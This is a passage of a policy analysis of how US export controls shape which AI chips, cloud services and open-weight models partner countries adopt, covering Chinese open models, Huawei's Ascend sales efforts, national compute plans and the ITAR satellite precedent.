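| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Domestic | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | about 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

If we leave out projects with no identified operator, American companies ran about three quarters of the AI projects by value:

56 ÷ (100 − 25) ≈ 75%

The zero for Chinese companies is surely too low, because information on Chinese projects is scarce. The data also end in the third quarter of 2024, before the Gulf agreements. But the data are consistent with IFP's figure of more than half for the American share of such investment in 2025.

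American and Chinese operators rarely invested in the same country. Among countries where investment could be linked to either, 26 had only American investment and eight had only Chinese. The eight were mostly in Africa and South Asia, and included Ghana, Zambia, Senegal and Bangladesh. Both were present in Chile, Kenya, Namibia, Norway and Saudi Arabia, where the American share was usually larger. The limited overlap may mean that the first supplier tends to keep a market, or only that each side builds where it already has customers.

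American and Chinese cloud providers overlap more in Southeast Asia than these figures suggest. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all run cloud regions (groups of data centres) in Singapore and run or have announced them in Indonesia, according to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026). Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent also sell cloud services there, and Alibaba and Huawei have data centres in the Gulf. But many cloud data centres have no AI chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a 2024 count by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, who found public cloud regions in 39 countries but GPUs in only 30 of them. The United States and China together had 49 regions with GPUs, and the rest of the world had 52.

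Europe shows how hard it is to displace an established cloud supplier. Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, estimated in 2025 that Amazon, Microsoft and Google held about 70 percent of the European cloud market and European companies held 15 percent, down from 29 percent in 2017. Customers moved to American clouds despite years of European concern about American surveillance.

### Whose models

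American companies lead the market for paid AI by a wide margin. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together.

Chinese developers do much better where the model is free. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) found that Chinese models accounted for about 17 percent of downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, in the year to August 2025, and American models for about 16 percent. Chinese models had a far larger share of usage among OpenRouter's top models in 2026, at 61 percent.

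None of these figures measures what partner countries use. Download counts are a poor guide to use because a company might download a model once and serve a million people with it, while an automated test might download the same model a thousand times. OpenRouter's figures probably lean towards cheap models because its users are price-conscious. Revenue has the opposite bias, because a free model can be widely used and earn its developer nothing.

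Language may give Chinese models another advantage. CNAS wrote in December 2025 that Chinese open-weight models outperformed American alternatives in many languages, including less common ones. That matters in countries such as Indonesia and Egypt, though most English-language tests don't measure it.

Big organisations may be more cautious than individual developers. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) found that researchers in the United States and China engaged with Chinese open models at broadly similar rates. US patents, however, commonly referred to American models and almost never to Chinese ones. Companies may avoid Chinese models in commercial products, or their lawyers may prefer not to mention them in patents.

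### Whose software

Software is the hardest layer to measure. Nobody publishes how many programmers in each partner country depend on Nvidia's tools, although almost everyone who uses its chips relies on them to some extent.

Much of the other software is open. vLLM, which began at the University of California, Berkeley, manages a chip's memory better, and Jin and colleagues report that it can serve two to four times as many requests without making users wait longer. A company in Jakarta can use vLLM to run a Chinese model. That counts as building on American software, but it gives Washington almost no leverage, because anyone can keep a copy.

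In November 2026, Nvidia had an agreement to buy Hugging Face, so an American chip company may soon own the main website from which people download Chinese models. In Farrell and Newman's terms, the site would be a hub but a weak chokepoint, because developers can put the same files on other sites.

### Chinese models on American chips

Any chip with enough memory and suitable software can run an open-weight model. Many Chinese developers trained their models on Nvidia chips, so these models usually run on Nvidia hardware with little extra work.

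Suppose an Indonesian hospital group wants an AI system to summarise patient records. The best chips it can get are American. A Chinese open-weight model is free to download, handles Indonesian well, and can run inside the hospital so records never leave. The group can also adapt the model to medical language. Jin and colleagues found that the best adaptations of open models repeatedly matched or beat the developer's original release of the same size, especially among small models. Since the order that cut off Anthropic's foreign users in June 2026, the group has also had a new reason to prefer a model that nobody can withdraw.

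The hospital is a customer for only part of the American AI stack. Nvidia earns revenue from the chips, and the United States can block future chip sales, but American AI developers earn nothing. If the hospital owns its chips, the US government also can't see how it uses the model or switch the model off. China's power over the hospital is limited too, because the model keeps working without its developer. But the hospital may come to depend on Chinese updates and may inherit biases or hidden weaknesses in the model.

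This undermines the claim that countries that buy American chips will also adopt the rest of the American stack. It is still better for the United States than losing the whole sale to Huawei. To get those countries to adopt American models as well, the United States would need open-weight models as cheap and adaptable as the Chinese ones.

Hedging tends to begin with models, partly because they are easier to replace than chips. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) argues that when a developer withholds a model, this delays only those who lack a substitute. In his mathematical model, each group finds a substitute at a constant average rate, and its average wait in years is one divided by that rate. He assumes rates of 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, which gives average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. The same reasoning applies to partner countries. A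 government that loses an American model can install an open one within days or weeks. If it loses access to American chips, it may wait years for an equally good alternative, so it has more reason to stay on good terms with its supplier.

### What Huawei has offered and delivered

Huawei has been looking for foreign buyers for its Ascend AI chips, but there is much more evidence of offers than of deliveries. In 2025 Bloomberg reported that Huawei had offered small numbers of older chips to buyers in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Thailand. In June 2026 Huawei was considering deploying Ascend chips in Latin America, according to *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says* (Patrick, 2026). By September it was also exploring markets such as Malaysia and Egypt, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign*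 (2026).

Huawei and Alibaba also sell "AI in a box", which CNAS describes as a package of Huawei chips, Alibaba cloud services and pre-trained models. It suits buyers with little technical expertise, a group the American AI Exports Program also targets. CNAS gives no sales figures for it.

The most serious prospect of a partner country looking elsewhere is in Malaysia. *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* (Stan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the government was leaning towards Huawei's Ascend 910C for a national AI project worth 2 billion ringgit (about $494 million). The project is meant to keep sensitive government data in the country and is managed by the state-linked company Telekom Malaysia, according to Telecompaper's *Malaysia considers using Huawei chips for USD 494 million national AI project*. If Malaysia chose Huawei, its government would be the first outside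 China to openly choose Chinese AI chips over American ones. The government had not signed anything when the report appeared in September 2026.

The $494 million sale would matter more as a precedent than for its size. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $107.6 billion in the quarter to October, or about $494 million every ten hours.

Huawei's small foreign sales may reflect legal risk and limited supply rather than buyers' dislike of its chips. In 2025 the US government warned that using Huawei's 910C chip anywhere could break American export rules, which may have deterred some buyers. Huawei also has few chips to spare. Exporting a tenth of its estimated 2026 output would supply the equivalent of about 88,000 H100s, while G42 alone could buy the equivalent of 133,000 under its first American approval.

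Huawei can partly get round this by renting out its chips, so that foreign developers could try them without buying any. On 30 November 2026 its cloud company began offering computing power from the newer Ascend 950 to overseas customers, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). Huawei says the service can keep a training run going for 40 days and recover from a failure within 10 minutes. But Chinese developers can't use the Ascend chips that serve customers abroad, so the shortage still limits how much Huawei can offer.

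### National plans that buy more Nvidia chips

Many governments want their own computing power. In 2025 the European Commission announced plans for up to five "AI gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips. The 500,000 chips needed for all five would cost $12.5 billion even at CSIS's price of $25,000 per H100, and most of that would probably go to Nvidia or another American designer. Europe's fastest supercomputer, JUPITER in Germany, already uses about 24,000 Nvidia chips. By late 2025, India's national AI programme had arranged access to about 38,000 AI chips, mostly from Nvidia, and was offering them to local researchers and startups at subsidised prices.

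These plans reduce some kinds of dependence more than others:

| What could go wrong | Renting an American model online | Owning Nvidia chips and running an open-weight model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The US orders the model's developer to cut off foreigners | Service stops | No effect |
| An American cloud company ends the contract | Service may stop | No effect |
| The US refuses licences for new chips | Service may continue from America | Existing chips work, but the country can't expand or replace them |

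A country that builds its own data centre is better protected against a sudden cutoff but becomes a more direct customer of Nvidia. It also has to keep buying to maintain its share of the world's AI computing power. That total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, so a country that only doubles its own computing power each year loses share.

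Europe may struggle to keep up in AI computing power. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that in 2031 Europe will have about 5 percent of the world's total, China 15 percent, and the rest of the world outside the United States 11 percent. That would leave the United States with about 69 percent, close to its current share. The forecast measures computing power by electricity use, so its figures are only roughly comparable with Epoch AI's.

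A country also does not always control the data centres on its soil. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the AI supply chain into 137 elements and compares the positions countries hold with their national strategies. Swiss companies hold nine positions, but only one of those activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnam hosts four, while Vietnamese companies hold one. The strategies tend to focus on visible items such as language models and large investments, and overlook packaging, networking equipment and materials. A country could follow such a strategy successfully and still depend on foreign suppliers at several points in the chain.

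The US government has tried to benefit from this wish for independence. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, told an AI summit in India that American companies could build other countries' AI infrastructure for them: "They build it; it's yours." Muhaj and Kennedy (2026), in *The AI Race Will Be Won in the Market*, welcome the aim but argue that unpredictable export rules undermine it. They say partners are already hedging, but give no data on how many buyers have changed suppliers because of the rules.

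The countries that CSIS thought might cooperate on their own simpler chips and models have so far mostly combined American chips with open-weight models, many of them Chinese. This makes them more independent in software than in hardware.

### The satellites built without American parts

Critics of export controls often point to what happened to American satellite makers after 1999. Two American companies, Hughes and Loral, had given Chinese engineers technical help after failed rocket launches. Congress responded by moving commercial satellites onto the list of controlled weapons, which put them under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). A European manufacturer that used even one listed American part then needed US government permission to send the finished satellite to a Chinese launch site.

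The French company Alcatel, whose space business later became part of Thales Alenia Space, designed a satellite that avoided such parts. China launched one, Chinasat 6B, in 2007. The next year The Economist reported in *Earthbound* that America's share of commercial satellite manufacturing had fallen from an average of 83 percent before the change to 50 percent.

People still disagree about how much of that fall the controls caused. The telecoms boom ended at about the same time, and satellite orders slumped. The market was also so small that a few contracts could change market shares a lot. If customers order 20 large satellites in a year, two orders are worth 10 percentage points. European governments also wanted a strong space industry regardless of US policy. Exchange rates, however, cannot explain why American companies lost market share, because the euro rose from less than $1 in early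 2002 to about $1.50 in 2008, which made European satellites more expensive for foreign buyers. The controls probably did real damage, but the 33-point drop doesn't show how much.

Avoiding American parts also proved difficult. Thales Alenia Space abandoned its ITAR-free line in 2013, after US officials found that an American supplier had wrongly classified some of the components. A year later the United States moved most commercial satellites back to the Commerce Department's less restrictive list.

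AI chips are harder to replace than satellite parts were. Europe already had experienced satellite manufacturers in 1999, whereas no partner country today has a company that can match Nvidia. AI models are more like satellite parts, because capable foreign alternatives already exist. If the satellite precedent holds, controls on models pose a greater risk to American companies than controls on chips.

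### Did the rules cause any of this?

Nobody has published a study that isolates the effect of US export controls on which AI partner countries adopt. Because computing power is growing so fast everywhere, such a study should compare countries' growth rates instead of their totals. Suppose two neighbouring countries start out with these numbers of chips, and only one of them then faces a new licence requirement (the numbers are invented):

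| | Before | A year later | Growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New licence requirement | 20,000 | 50,000 | 2.5-fold |
| No new requirement | 10,000 | 33,000 | 3.3-fold |

If the first country had grown as fast as the second, it would have 66,000 chips, so the rule seems to have reduced its total by 16,000, or 24 percent. But if one company moved a 5,000-chip project across the border to avoid the licence, the countries would have had 55,000 and 28,000 chips without the rule, and both would have grown about 2.8-fold. In that case, the rule reduced the first country's total by only 5,000 chips, or 9 percent. The comparison exaggerates the effect because the move also raised the second country's growth, against which the first country is measured.

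US licensing may have affected where data centres were built after October 2023, when the United States began requiring licences for Gulf countries but not for Malaysia. Malaysia's data centres then grew extremely quickly, while the UAE waited for licences. The Gulf licensing rule does not explain the whole difference, because some of Malaysia's growth came from Chinese companies that could not get the same chips at home. On CSIS's figures, ByteDance alone would lease about 18 percent of Malaysia's capacity by 2027.

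The UAE got an exemption in July 2026 and Saudi Arabia did not. It is hard to isolate the exemption's effect by comparing the two countries, because the UAE already had bigger projects under way and a war with Iran affected both.

Several other causes can look like effects of the rules. Each of them should leave different traces:

| Other cause | What would point to it |
| --- | --- |
| Chip shortages | Buyers who need no licence also wait |
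| Price | Chinese models gain users even where American ones are easy to get |
| Power supply | Projects stall after their chips have been approved |
| Open licences | American open-weight models gain users too |

The best available clue about demand for models comes from American developers. US export controls do not stop them from using American models, yet Jin and colleagues found that they took up new open models from the United States and China about as quickly as Chinese developers did. Price, quality and the freedom to modify a model can evidently attract users without export controls, and probably explain much of the demand in partner countries too.

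The controls may still have helped create the supply of open Chinese models. Jin and colleagues measured how often developers copied language-model projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, to work on them. Around major US policy announcements, weekly copying rose by 143 per 1,000 projects associated with China and by 12 per 1,000 associated with the United States. The difference was largest around controls on advanced computing, which suggests that the controls pushed Chinese developers towards open models that others could then adopt.

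The evidence that the chip controls helped Chinese open models spread is only a correlation. China's government was promoting open-source software before the controls, and Chinese companies had commercial reasons to give models away. The research did not test whether the controls changed what people use in third countries. For now it is reasonable to think the controls made Chinese open models somewhat more common, but nobody knows by how much.

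For chips, the main complication is shortages. Nvidia's commitments to buy supplies rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in a single quarter, a sign that it expects demand to keep growing. While buyers everywhere are waiting for chips, few will give up their place in the queue because of a two-month licence review. The third premise has therefore held up well, but under unusually favourable conditions. It will face a harder test if chips become plentiful, or if Huawei has enough to deliver quickly.

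The effect of power supply is easier to separate from that of licensing, at least in principle. Richardson and colleagues recorded project delays and cancellations, and the reasons backers gave for them. Updating that record to 2027 could show whether projects in restricted countries fail more often, and whether they fail for lack of chips or lack of electricity.

The November 2026 rule gives researchers their next chance to measure how export controls affect AI adoption. They could compare Brazil with Chile, or Indonesia with the Philippines, since neither Chile nor the Philippines faces the new general licence requirement. They would have to track who owns the chips as well as how many arrive. American companies don't need the licence, so the number of chips in Brazil could keep growing while the share owned by Brazilian companies shrinks.
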